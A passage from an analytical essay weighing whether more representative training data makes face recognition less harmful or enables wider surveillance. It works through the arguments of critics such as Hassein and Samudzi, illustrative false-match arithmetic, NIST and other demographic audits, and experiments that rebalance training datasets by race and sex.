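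Unequal watching is not always wrong, though. Swimmers welcome a lifeguard who watches them, even though they do not watch back. Lyons's criteria for ethical systems, "transparency, volition, and reciprocity", can explain why, because swimmers know about the lifeguard and can leave the pool. Lyons once built a wearable device that lets musicians control sound effects by moving their mouths, and its use is also voluntary. By this test, a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it is acceptable, but a police camera on the only road to the station is not. The argument therefore applies to uses of face recognition that people cannot refuse, not to all face recognition.

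Better data can still matter for those uses. Suppose two women walk past the same police camera, and officers stop one of them because of a false match. The camera has watched both women, but the one who was stopped is worse off, and better data might have spared her. Lyons would probably reply by asking, as in the essay, whether large companies' efforts to remove bias from their data will amount to more than "ethics bluewashing", that is, a show of good conduct. If such efforts mainly help companies sell surveillance, they do harm that the woman who avoids a stop does not see.

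### The case for staying hard to recognise

Nabil Hassein, a software developer in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, had made that cost the centre of the argument four years earlier. Hassein had heard Joy Buolamwini, of a campaign group called the Algorithmic Justice League, describe putting on a white mask so that software would detect her face. Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, sympathises with her but asks who would benefit from software that reliably identifies Black people. The argument can be put in four steps:

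1. The people who control face recognition on any large scale will mostly be oppressors of Black people, above all the police.
2. Software that recognises Black people reliably will make it easier for them to watch Black people.
3. Software that fails to recognise Black people gives them "some temporary advantages".
4. So Black people have no reason to help improve it, and could demand that police stop using it.

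As evidence of how police use the technology, Hassein cites Georgetown University research that found half of American adults were in a police face recognition database. Hassein also reports that Baltimore police used the technology to identify people at the protests after Freddie Gray's death.

In *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces* (2019), an article for The Daily Beast, Zoé Samudzi calls the argument about wrongful arrests well-meaning but thinks it misunderstands the police, who regularly arrest Black people for "fitting the description" and so treat them as interchangeable whatever the software's result. Samudzi writes that helping to make the software more accurate would be "at best, a pyrrhic victory". As a precedent, Samudzi cites Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which boosted its flash by 42% to make up for the extra light that dark skin absorbs. South Africa's apartheid government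 used it to photograph Black people for the passbooks that controlled their movements. The example shows that a government can put a more inclusive camera to oppressive use, but not that the better photographs let the government control more people.

Another argument concerns legitimacy. e-flux's introduction to an essay by the journalist Ali Breland describes a rift among campaigners for criminal justice reform. Some want more diverse training data, such as IBM's, so that software identifies Black faces more accurately. Others want to abandon the technology because improving it would give a racist system of policing an "objective" veneer. On this view, better data does harm even if it changes no matches, because it makes a council or a jury more willing to trust the police. Toft Djanegara borrows the term "predatory inclusion" from the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor for programmes that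 claim to include marginalised people but do them more harm than good.

The step about temporary advantages has a technical problem. A wanted person escapes notice when the software misses a match or fails to detect a face, as it did with Buolamwini. But thin training data mostly adds false matches. The Federation of American Scientists notes that NIST finds fairly small differences between groups in missed matches and much larger ones in false positives. A Black man who walks past a camera with badly trained software is therefore only a little harder to find if he is on the watchlist, and considerably more likely to be stopped if he is not. The police might still give up the software because of frequent false alarms, but by then the people it wrongly matched would already have been harmed.

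Buolamwini treats inclusion as only part of the answer. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she warns in the same sentence of recognition failures and an infrastructure for surveillance, and she calls for "biometric rights" over people's faces and voices.

### Failing to remove harm and increasing it

Critics of more representative datasets make two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that these datasets do not remove the harm, and the stronger is that they increase it.

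A critic can establish the weak claim by showing one serious harm that remains when the software is equally accurate for everyone. Frequent searches of one group would be enough, as would a correct match that exposes a protester. Lyons and Stanley argue for the weak claim, and Stevens and Keyes's history also supports it. The claim is modest, since it would be true even if better data prevented nine in ten wrongful matches.

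The strong claim requires a comparison with how much harm would have occurred if developers had not improved their data. Even if harm rose after the improvement, it might have risen faster without it. Hassein and Samudzi need something like the strong claim, because a person who accepts only the weak one has no reason to refuse an improvement.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, more accurate systems may spread so widely that they produce more errors in total, which would make the strong claim true.

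false matches = searches of people who are not in the gallery × false positive rate per search

Nearly everyone scanned by a street camera is not on the police watchlist, so any match for them is false. Suppose a police force scans 10,000 such people a year with a false positive rate of 1%, which produces 100 false matches. If more representative training data cuts the rate to 0.1% and the force responds by scanning 20 times as many people, false matches double to 200, even though each scan is a tenth as likely to produce one.

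| | Searches a year | False positive rate | False matches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, present use | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Better software, present use | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Better software, 20 times the use | 200,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Old software, 20 times the use | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 |

False matches increase whenever searches grow by a larger factor than the error rate falls, even if the gap in error rates between groups closes. Suppose 10,000 searches a year are split evenly between a group with a false positive rate of 1% and a group with a rate of 0.1%, which produces 50 and 5 false matches. If better data lowers the first group's rate to 0.1% and searches increase twentyfold, each group will have 100 false matches a year. An auditor comparing error rates would find that the bias had gone, even though both groups would have more false matches than before.

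The force might also use its more accurate software to search a longer watchlist. If the list had ten times as many faces and the match threshold stayed the same, the false positive rate per search would rise back to about 1%, the rate before the training data improved. The software would then produce about 2,000 false matches a year.

The last row of the table matters most for the strong claim. If the force would have scanned 200,000 people anyway, better data prevented 1,800 false matches. If it would have stayed at 10,000, better data led to 100 extra ones. The old software would produce more false matches than the new software's 200 if use more than doubled, so the strong claim holds in this example only if use would have less than doubled without the improvement.

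These figures leave out the harm from correct matches, which also grows with the number of searches. Someone who thinks correct matches do more harm than false ones could accept the strong claim even if false matches fell, but they would still have to show that better data caused the extra searches.

### Whether accuracy drives adoption

The strong claim therefore rests on the assumption that police and companies use face recognition more because it has become more accurate. Some evidence supports this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years for decades, while the technology has spread, especially on phones and at borders. The Federation also writes that the technical advances behind the gains since the mid-2010s enabled rapid adoption. But an advance can make wider use possible without being the reason for it, and two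 trends rising together are weak evidence that one causes the other. Cameras and computing also became much cheaper over those decades.

Xiang's history suggests otherwise. If police bought software that was unreliable on Black faces, its unreliability did not stop them, and fixing it may not encourage them much. The two views are partly compatible, because a force might run a few searches with poor software and many with good software.

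Improving accuracy for one group also has little effect on the overall accuracy that a buyer sees. Suppose that a tenth of the people a police force searches belong to a group with a false positive rate of 1%, while everybody else has a rate of 0.1%. Better data that brings the group's rate down to 0.1% cuts its false matches by 90%, but the overall rate falls only from 0.19% to 0.1%. The share of searches without a false positive rises from 99.81% to 99.9%, which is unlikely to persuade a police chief to buy 20 times as many cameras.

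The legitimacy argument is more plausible, since a council that refuses face recognition because of its racial errors may accept it once a developer has fixed them. Criticism can hold the technology back. Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020) recounts that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft publicly distanced themselves from police face recognition in June 2020. Xiang attributes IBM's withdrawal partly to the controversy over its Diversity in Faces dataset. In that case, an attempt at more diverse data helped drive a company out of the business, the opposite of what the legitimacy argument predicts.

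If developers fix the errors, a council that objected only to the bias would have no objection left, but objections to surveillance would be as strong as before. This is a problem for Hassein, who proposes demanding that the police give up "such unreliable surveillance technologies". Better data could satisfy that demand even if the police kept every camera. Campaigners who expect the software to improve would do better to base their case on surveillance.

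Police search logs could test the assumption that police use facial recognition more as it becomes more accurate. Some software updates cut false positives sharply, and their release dates are known. A researcher could compare forces that received such an update with similar forces that use another company's software. If searches rose faster in the forces that received the update, accuracy probably does drive use. If searches in both sets continued as before, the assumption would be false for forces that already have the technology. For forces deciding whether to buy it, council minutes and purchasing records would show whether anybody asked how error rates differ between demographic groups, and whether smaller differences changed the vote.

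### Those whom software misidentifies now

Refusing better data causes harm now, while the future surveillance that critics want to prevent is still a prediction. In the table, a police force that keeps its old software and does not change how it uses it has 90 more false matches a year than it would with better software. Most of the people in those 90 matches would belong to the group the critics want to protect.

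Samudzi replies that police would arrest many of them anyway for fitting a description. That may be true of some, but a false match gives an officer a reason to stop a person whom no witness has described. Hassein can correctly reply that a ban would protect all 100 people, not just 90, and Xiang also thinks that prohibiting police use would settle the matter there. But a campaigner can ask for both a ban and better data, unless better data makes the ban less likely.

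If it does, the force would have 10 false matches a year with better data and no prospect of a ban. Without better data, it would have 100 if there is no ban and none if there is one. Refusing better data therefore reduces the expected number of false matches only if refusal makes a ban more than 90% likely that year, and few campaigns have such odds. The required odds are lower for anyone who gives much weight to the harm of correct matches, because a ban would end that harm too and better data would not. They are also lower if the force would use better software to scan many more people. At 20 times the use, the better software would produce more false matches than the old software does now, so refusing better data would reduce false matches even with no chance of a ban.

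## Audits and benchmarks of unequal error rates

The number of people better data could spare from a wrongful match depends on how much error rates now differ between groups. Researchers have reported such differences for more than 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the public debate, however, goes back to three tests from 2018 and 2019. These tests measured quite different things, and the most famous one did not test face recognition.

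### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing face datasets, so they built a new test set balanced by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The highest error rate among the three programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, compared with 50% for random guessing.

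The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++. All three had updated their products within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The study also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misjudged 31.37% of darker-skinned women and 8.66% of all faces, while Kairos's misjudged 22.50% and 6.60%. The contrast suggests that bad publicity pushed the named companies to act, but it doesn't prove this, because there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving too.

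The audits show that companies could quickly narrow a gap in how accurately their software guesses gender. Many people have wrongly cited them as evidence of how often face recognition mistakes one Black woman for another.

### Members of Congress and the mugshots

In 2018 the ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, by searching for members of Congress in a gallery of mugshots. The software matched 28 of the 535 members (about 5%) to other people, and a disproportionate number of those 28 were people of colour.

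Amazon made two objections to the ACLU's test, according to the Federation of American Scientists. First, the ACLU had used the default match threshold of 80%, which Amazon said was suitable for finding celebrities on social media, but its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Second, the mugshots might have included disproportionately many people of colour, which would produce more false matches for members of colour. The ACLU replied that a product with an inaccurate default setting and little guidance was dangerous in itself.

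The first objection concerns the number of false matches, and the ACLU's reply to it is reasonable, since a busy police department may well leave a default setting unchanged. The second concerns the racial skew and is harder to answer because of the watchlist imbalance effect. The ACLU could have settled this point by repeating the search with equal numbers of mugshots from each group.

### NIST's test of 189 programs

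NIST ran the first large test, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The researchers ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers at the US border. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries with fairly little long-distance immigration.

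They also kept each program's threshold the same for everybody, as a real system does. Most academic studies had compared groups' missed matches at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any gap in false positives.

At a single threshold, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Among the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

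Missed matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in the lower-quality border photographs.

Several programs from China were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may play a role. A few identification programs, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable gap in false positives, so large gaps are avoidable.

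The industry responded that the rates were tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 programs tested on mugshots had a false positive rate above 1% for any group. In one example, the rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. But these rates are for a single comparison, and NIST replies that the chance of a false match grows with the number of photos searched. At a rate of 0.1%, searching photos of 1,000 Black women for one who is not among them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. For 1,000 Black men at 0.025%, the chance would be 22%.

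### Absolute and relative gaps

Each side was quoting a different kind of gap. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The relative gap is their ratio. The two can move in different directions, as these invented false positive rates show:

| Software | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2% | 2% | 1.8 points | 10 |
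| New, both rates cut to a tenth | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.18 points | 10 |
| New, group A gains more | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.19 points | 20 |
| Poor for everyone | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 1 |

In 10,000 searches of each group, the old software wrongly matches 200 people from group B and 20 from group A, a difference of 180 and a ratio of 10. When both rates fall to a tenth, the difference drops to 18 but the ratio stays at 10. In the third row, the ratio doubles even though the software wrongly matches people from group B far less often than the old software did. In the last row, the ratio is 1, but each group has 500 false matches, more than either had with the old software. Somebody choosing software on group B's behalf should look at group B's own error rate before any ratio.

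Progress in accuracy may also leave the ratio unchanged because of how accuracy is measured. NIST's main tests set each program's threshold to produce a chosen overall false positive rate, such as 0.003%, and then count missed matches. By that measure, errors fell to a third between 2020 and 2025, and the best program in January 2025 missed only 0.13% of matches. The improvement is in missed matches, where the gaps between groups were already small. An operator can turn some of it into fewer false positives by raising the threshold, but the false positives need not become more evenly spread across groups. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers who entered NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce missed matches overall.

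The ratio still matters because real conditions can be much worse than test conditions. Suppose poor images multiply both rates in the table's second row by 50. Group A's rate becomes 1% and group B's becomes 10%, so the absolute gap grows from 0.18 to 9 percentage points. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a high ratio in good conditions may be a sign of a large absolute gap in bad ones. But a ratio of two hardly matters for a phone that makes one error in a billion attempts.

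### The latest figures

NIST publishes its current results as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Its verification table dates from March 2025. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the testers compare photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups. To compare regions, NIST takes the geometric mean of the ten rates within each region by multiplying them and taking the tenth root. This stops one extreme rate from dominating. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but their geometric mean is 10.

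From these data, the Federation of American Scientists calculated average ratios for the ten top-performing programs:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35 | 2.9 |

The gaps by region, age and sex compound. The best program wrongly matched West African women over 65 in about one comparison in 50, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. The Federation gives the ratio as 358, close to the roughly 300 expected if the separate gaps simply multiplied.

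An average over ten programs does not describe any program a police force could buy, and the differences between programs are large enough to matter more than the average. Grother and colleagues declined to publish such averages, comparing them to an average of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami.

Those differences are clear in NIST's newer material on identification, updated in December 2025. The testers searched a gallery of about 350,000 travellers, with thresholds set so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women gave a false positive. In one program, no group's rate was more than three times that, but in another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. In another NIST example, West African women had 19 times the rate of Eastern European women.

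Part of each gap comes from the gallery, which held very unequal numbers of each group. NIST's rough correction is to divide a group's false positive rate by the number of its members in the gallery:

| Group | Women in the gallery | Gap per search | Gap per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asian | 94,115 | 200 | about 60 |
| West African | 10,675 | 19 | about 50 |

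The two gaps are similar per comparison but look very different per search because this gallery contained few potential lookalikes for West African women. The per-search results therefore did not reflect most of the software's weakness on their faces. In a gallery with more lookalikes, such as one in Lagos, the same software would produce many more false matches.

Whether the gaps are shrinking depends on the company. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced all three ratios (region, sex and age) over time. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed records. Buyers therefore can't assume a newer version is fairer, but the three successes show that developers can narrow the gaps.

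### A ratio of 23 or 1.5

Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that false match rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. If he is right, Black people would still suffer three false matches for every two among an equal number of white people searched, but the gap would be far smaller than NIST's figures suggest. Klare has a commercial interest in a low number, and the Federation gives no data to support it. Even so, NIST's ratios could overstate the gap that a police force or shop would see, for several reasons.

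The size of the measured gap depends partly on which groups are compared. In NIST's tests, Eastern Europeans generally have the lowest false positive rates and West Africans are among those with the highest, so comparing them gives close to the widest gap available. NIST used country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. It left out Britain, France and the United States for the same reason, which means its regional groups don't include Black Londoners, for example. The proxy is also crude within countries, since "Nigerian" covers Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, and NIST has no finer labels. Countries may also use different cameras and lighting, so some of the apparent gap between peoples may come from how the photographs were taken.

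Mislabelled photographs can also inflate a country's measured false positive rate. Suppose that testers compare a million pairs of photographs from one country, each supposedly showing two different people, and the software wrongly matches 20. Another 30 pairs actually show one person whom officials filed under two names. The software correctly matches those too, so the test counts 50 false positives. If a country with clean records had two per million, the true ratio of 10 would appear as 25. Grother lists such labelling errors among the causes of suspiciously high scores. About 0.2% of the people in NIST's identification gallery have photographs labelled with different sexes, so its records certainly contain mistakes or changes of some kind.

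Very narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, also contain fewer people, so their error rates are less certain, and the ratio of two uncertain rates is less certain still. This is a reason to treat the ratio of 358 with more caution than the ratio of 23.

Klare's company could help settle the matter by publishing false positive rates for Black and white Americans at the threshold its customers use. Until someone publishes those rates, the claimed figure of 1.5 is unsupported, while the figure of 23 is well measured but applies to a slightly different question.

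### What good photographs hide

Other limits of the tests could mean that the gap in error rates is larger in actual use. Grother and colleagues used no images from CCTV or the internet in *FRVT Part 3*. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (2025), Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher object that NIST's photographs are far cleaner than those from a rainy street or a crowded stadium. They add that NIST's galleries hold up to 12 million faces, while some companies search hundreds of millions.

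NIST accepts that it lacks some kinds of bad photograph, but says the gap in false positives appears even in good ones. Poor images may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the program, and nobody has yet fully worked out how they affect each one. The critics are still right that reported accuracy does not carry over to the street. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best program for matching mugshots missed about one match in 500 in good conditions, but one in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs.

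Poor image quality can also cause errors when software detects faces, before it compares them. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, added noise and other flaws to photographs and found that commercial face detectors performed worst on people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-looking or dimly lit. NIST's false-positive ratios do not include these detection failures.

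Companies choose whether to submit software to NIST, so one with an embarrassing gap in error rates can avoid testing. The prototypes they submit may also differ from the products they sell. NIST does not test the galleries that companies supply, such as Clearview's billions of faces from the internet. The Federation suggests that governments could make testing a condition of buying the software, which would put particularly strong pressure on companies that sell to the police.

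The ratios are also of little use for police searches that have no threshold, because the software returns the same number of faces whoever is in the probe image. The outcome depends on how the officer chooses among them.

### Self-declared race in Brazilian videos

In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these limits, the labels and the clean photographs. They took 30-second clips from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians and searched 547,519 frames against a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their own race or colour when they registered as candidates. One official category, *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in the 2022 census, has no exact equivalent in American or European datasets.

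The researchers tested one widely used type of network on frames grouped by difficulty. The network ranked the right person first in 99.97% of easy searches and 98.97% of medium ones, with little difference between groups, but in only 19.10% of hard searches. In the hard searches, accuracy was highest for White politicians, followed by Black and *parda* politicians, and lowest for those in the *yellow* (East Asian) and Indigenous categories.

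This supports the view that gaps widen as images get worse, but less strongly than it seems. The researchers called a frame hard if a network gave it a low similarity score against the person's own portrait, so the low success rate is partly built into the definition. These searches also measure only failures to find the right person, which depend heavily on image quality. They don't measure how often the software returns a match for somebody who is absent from the gallery. When the researchers ran searches in which the person might be absent, the Indigenous group had the highest accuracy instead of one of the lowest. Self-declared labels have problems too, because electoral quotas and public funding may influence what candidates declare, as Diano and colleagues note.

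### Chatbots that compare faces

Developers have also begun to try matching faces with multimodal language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots that accept pictures. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) gave nine small open models two photographs at a time and asked them to score from 0 to 100 how likely the photographs were to show the same person. None came close to the accuracy of ordinary face recognition software. On a test set with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, the best model had an error rate of 29.46% at the threshold where the rates of false positives and missed matches are equal. Two models did little better than guessing.

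On a second test set, five of the eight models that gave usable scores had their highest error rate on Caucasian faces, contrary to the usual pattern. A buyer who used NIST's results to predict which groups such a model would fail could therefore protect the wrong people. Some of the worst models also appeared fair because their error rates were about equally high for every group, as in the last row of the table of invented rates.

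Öztürk and colleagues warn that ratios between error rates become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. Their balanced test set has 3,000 pairs of different people in each group. At a threshold that allows one false positive in 1,000 pairs, each group would average about three false positives. Chance alone could easily give one group two and another four, a ratio of two even if their true rates were the same. NIST can measure much smaller rates because it compares more than a billion pairs.

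## Experiments that change the training data

An audit can measure an error gap but cannot show what caused it. In NIST's 2019 test, several programs developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. These programs may have been trained on more East Asian faces, but the developers also chose their own networks and training methods. To isolate the effect of the training set, researchers train the same kind of network several times, change only whose faces it learns from, and test every version on the same photographs.

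In 2011, before today's networks, Phillips and colleagues trained and tested software on white and Asian faces from a 2006 NIST test. According to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019), they found that accuracy dropped severely when the training faces and the test faces came from different races. This is good evidence that training data matters, but it doesn't show how much changing each group's share of the data would help a developer who already has some faces from every group.

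### From a skewed set to a balanced one

Wang and Deng built two representative training sets from photographs of celebrities, whom they sorted into four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each group. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million images of 38,000 people, in roughly the proportions of the world's population. People from East Asia and India made up 44% of the world's population but about 8% of the training sets in common use at the time.

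The usual test for these networks is Racial Faces in the Wild, which has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each group. The network classifies each pair as showing one person or two, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Wang and Deng first kept the training set at 12,000 people and changed only the mix, always giving the three other groups equal shares:

| Caucasian share | African share | Errors on Caucasian pairs | Errors on African pairs |
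|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| 60% | 13% | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 10% | 9.3% | 17.0% |

Accuracy on each group improved when the training set included more of its members, which is consistent with the case for representative data, but the effect was modest. Doubling the number of African people in the training set from 1,200 to 2,400 cut errors on pairs of African faces by 7%.

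They then trained the same network on each of the two full datasets, using the ArcFace method:

| Training set | Caucasian errors | Indian errors | Asian errors | African errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface | 2.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Balancedface | 3.8% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

The ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates fell from 2.3 to 1.6, mainly because the network got worse at recognizing Caucasian faces. Accuracy rose by a tenth of a percentage point for African faces and fell for Asian and Indian faces. Globalface has 10,000 more people than Balancedface, so the comparison mixes the effect of balance with the effect of size. With a simpler training method that has no margin, Balancedface reduced errors for African, Asian and Indian faces. The error rate for African faces fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, while the rate for Caucasian faces rose from 4.4% to 5.8%.

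### Skewed sets that beat the balanced one

If balance were what mattered, equal shares should give the most equal results. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They took people from Balancedface and made 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, which differed only in their racial mix. The sets were small, so error rates were high throughout. Four of the mixes show how misleading the gap can be as a guide:

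| Training mix | African errors | Asian errors | Caucasian errors | Indian errors | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 28.3% | 28.3% | 19.3% | 24.8% | 9.0 points |
| 60% African, the rest split equally | 24.0% | 28.0% | 19.3% | 24.2% | 8.7 points |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 23.6% | 27.1% | 16.3% | 22.9% | 10.8 points |
| A quarter African, three quarters Asian | 28.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 29.6% | 1.9 points |

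The mix in the last row had the smallest error gap of all 89, but every group did worse with it than with equal shares. The half African, half Caucasian mix had a wider gap than equal shares, but every group did better with it, including Asian and Indian people, who were not in the training data. A developer who chose a training set by error gap alone would pick the mix in the last row, which served all four groups worst.

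Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise a milder result, that raising the African share from 25% to 30% made the results more equal. This is weaker evidence, because they give no margin of error for the 89 mixes and small changes had erratic effects. As they replaced Indian people with African people about 84 at a time, their measure of inequality (the variance of the four accuracy rates) rose from 10.4 to 12.2, then fell to 8.2. With the 60% mix, the error rate for African people fell by more than four percentage points. That is too large to dismiss as noise, since the results usually varied by less than one point when they repeated similar experiments five times.

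In another experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues trained each network on 7,000 people from a single group. The network trained on Asian faces made errors on 28.2% of Asian pairs, more than the networks trained on African faces (25.0%) or Caucasian faces (23.6%). The Asian photographs in Balancedface were evidently poor training material. Gwilliam and colleagues suspected that face size was the cause, because Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training set than in the test set.

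Another possible cause is that Wang and Deng took two of the dataset's four groups partly from a different source. Their main source, a large collection of celebrity photographs called MS-Celeb-1M, gave them only 5,000 Asian and 2,000 Indian people, so they found the rest through Google and cleaned those images themselves. The added images may have had different lighting, poses or labelling mistakes.

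### Adding faces without taking any away

In these experiments, the training set has a fixed size, so including more people from one group means including fewer from another. A company that fails an audit would more likely keep the faces it has and collect extra ones. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated this in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*. They started with people from one racial group, then added people from the same group or another in steps, retraining the network after each step. They used three kinds of network and three datasets: Balancedface, the small Balanced Faces in the Wild, and VMER, which has many more photographs of each person.

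The researchers measured the chance that a pair of images showing the same person scores higher than a pair showing two different people, which does not depend on any one threshold. In every setting, adding faces from any group improved results for all groups. Adding faces from the group with the worst results helped that group most and narrowed the gap between groups. Adding faces from the group with the best results widened the gap, even when the training set had contained nobody from that group.

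Hong and colleagues therefore provide the clearest support for the case for better data, and they explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. If the size of the training set is fixed, recognition can get worse for Caucasian people as it improves for others, but this need not happen if the set grows. A larger set requires more photographs, however, and Hong and colleagues warn that collecting them can violate the privacy of the groups it is meant to help.

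Accuracy also depends on whether the added photographs show new people or people already in the set. Gwilliam and colleagues began with 10 images each of 2,500 people per group and compared two ways of adding 12,500 images to one group. Adding five photographs of each existing person nearly always improved accuracy more than adding 10 photographs each of 1,250 new people. A developer may therefore improve accuracy more by adding photographs of people already in the set than by finding new people, at least in sets this small.

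Hong and colleagues also looked for the odd behaviour of Balancedface in VMER and did not find it. In VMER, the best way to improve results for a group was to add people from that group. In Balancedface, adding African or Caucasian people improved results for Asian and Indian people more than adding Asian or Indian people did. The Balancedface pattern remained after they controlled for face size, so face size cannot be the whole explanation.

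The difference between datasets bears on a dispute about whether some groups' faces are inherently harder to recognise. Wang and Deng think they are, because their networks still did worse on other groups after balanced training, and the gap between African and Caucasian faces widened as they added blur and noise to the test photographs. Hong and colleagues caution against this conclusion because differences between the photographs could produce the same result. Their objection is persuasive, since if Asian faces were inherently hard to learn from, they should have been so in VMER too, and Chinese programs would have been unlikely to do so well on East Asian faces in NIST's test.

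### Equal numbers of men and women

Experiments on sex differences support the same conclusion. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya K.S. and colleagues (2020) found that software is less accurate for women for two reasons. Photographs of two different women tend to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two different men, and photographs of the same woman tend to get lower scores than photographs of the same man. The scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap more for women, so any threshold produces more errors.

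Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images of each. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of this research, describes the tests, which used two training sources and four sets of test faces: African-American, white American, Asian, and a set from the University of Notre Dame. The gap in accuracy between men and women persisted. It also persisted when the researchers kept only images with neutral expressions, only those with level heads, or only those with no hair or hat over the forehead.

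In a follow-up, *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero and two of the same colleagues tried seven mixes of men and women. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, equal numbers narrowed the gap, but a different mix narrowed it further. For both race and sex, then, equal shares are a reasonable starting point, but there is no reason to expect them to be the best mix.

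### Equal head-counts, unequal photographs

Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that counting people is the wrong way to judge balance. They are mainly concerned with test sets. They drew 200, 100 and then 50 people from each of eight groups in the large VGGFace2 dataset and found that the similarity scores hardly changed. The share of difficult images, such as dark, blurred or profile photographs, did affect accuracy, as did photographs filed under the wrong name.

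Datasets described as balanced seldom control for brightness, pose or image quality. In Balancedface and two balanced test sets, Wu and Bowyer found that the brightness of faces ranged from nearly black to nearly white. To make a better test set, they discarded about a million low-quality images from VGGFace2, along with 124,632 blurred images and 562,036 in which the face was not frontal enough. They removed another 49,468 because the labels seemed to name the wrong person. The groups in the finished set contain different numbers of people but are similar in brightness, pose and image quality.

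They compared it with Balanced Faces in the Wild, whose photographs also come from VGGFace2. In each test set, they chose the threshold that gave white men the same low false positive rate, then looked at how many times higher the rate was for other groups:

| Group | Balanced by head-count | Balanced by image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 16 |
| Black women | 36 | 30 |
| Black men | 16 | 5 |

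About two thirds of the apparent ratio disappeared for Asian women and Black men without any change to the software, but most of it remained for Black women. The test photographs therefore account for some of the gap that developers try to remove through training, but far from all of it.

Hair also complicates comparisons between men and women. Men show more of their faces in these photographs on average, which earlier researchers attributed to hairstyles. When Wu and Bowyer compared only pairs in which the visible areas of the two faces closely matched, the gap between men's and women's scores for pairs of the same person shrank by 24% on average. For pairs of different people, which can produce false positives, the gap shrank for Black faces but grew for white and Indian ones. Beards also had large effects. A training set with equal numbers of women and men could still show less of the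 women's faces on average.

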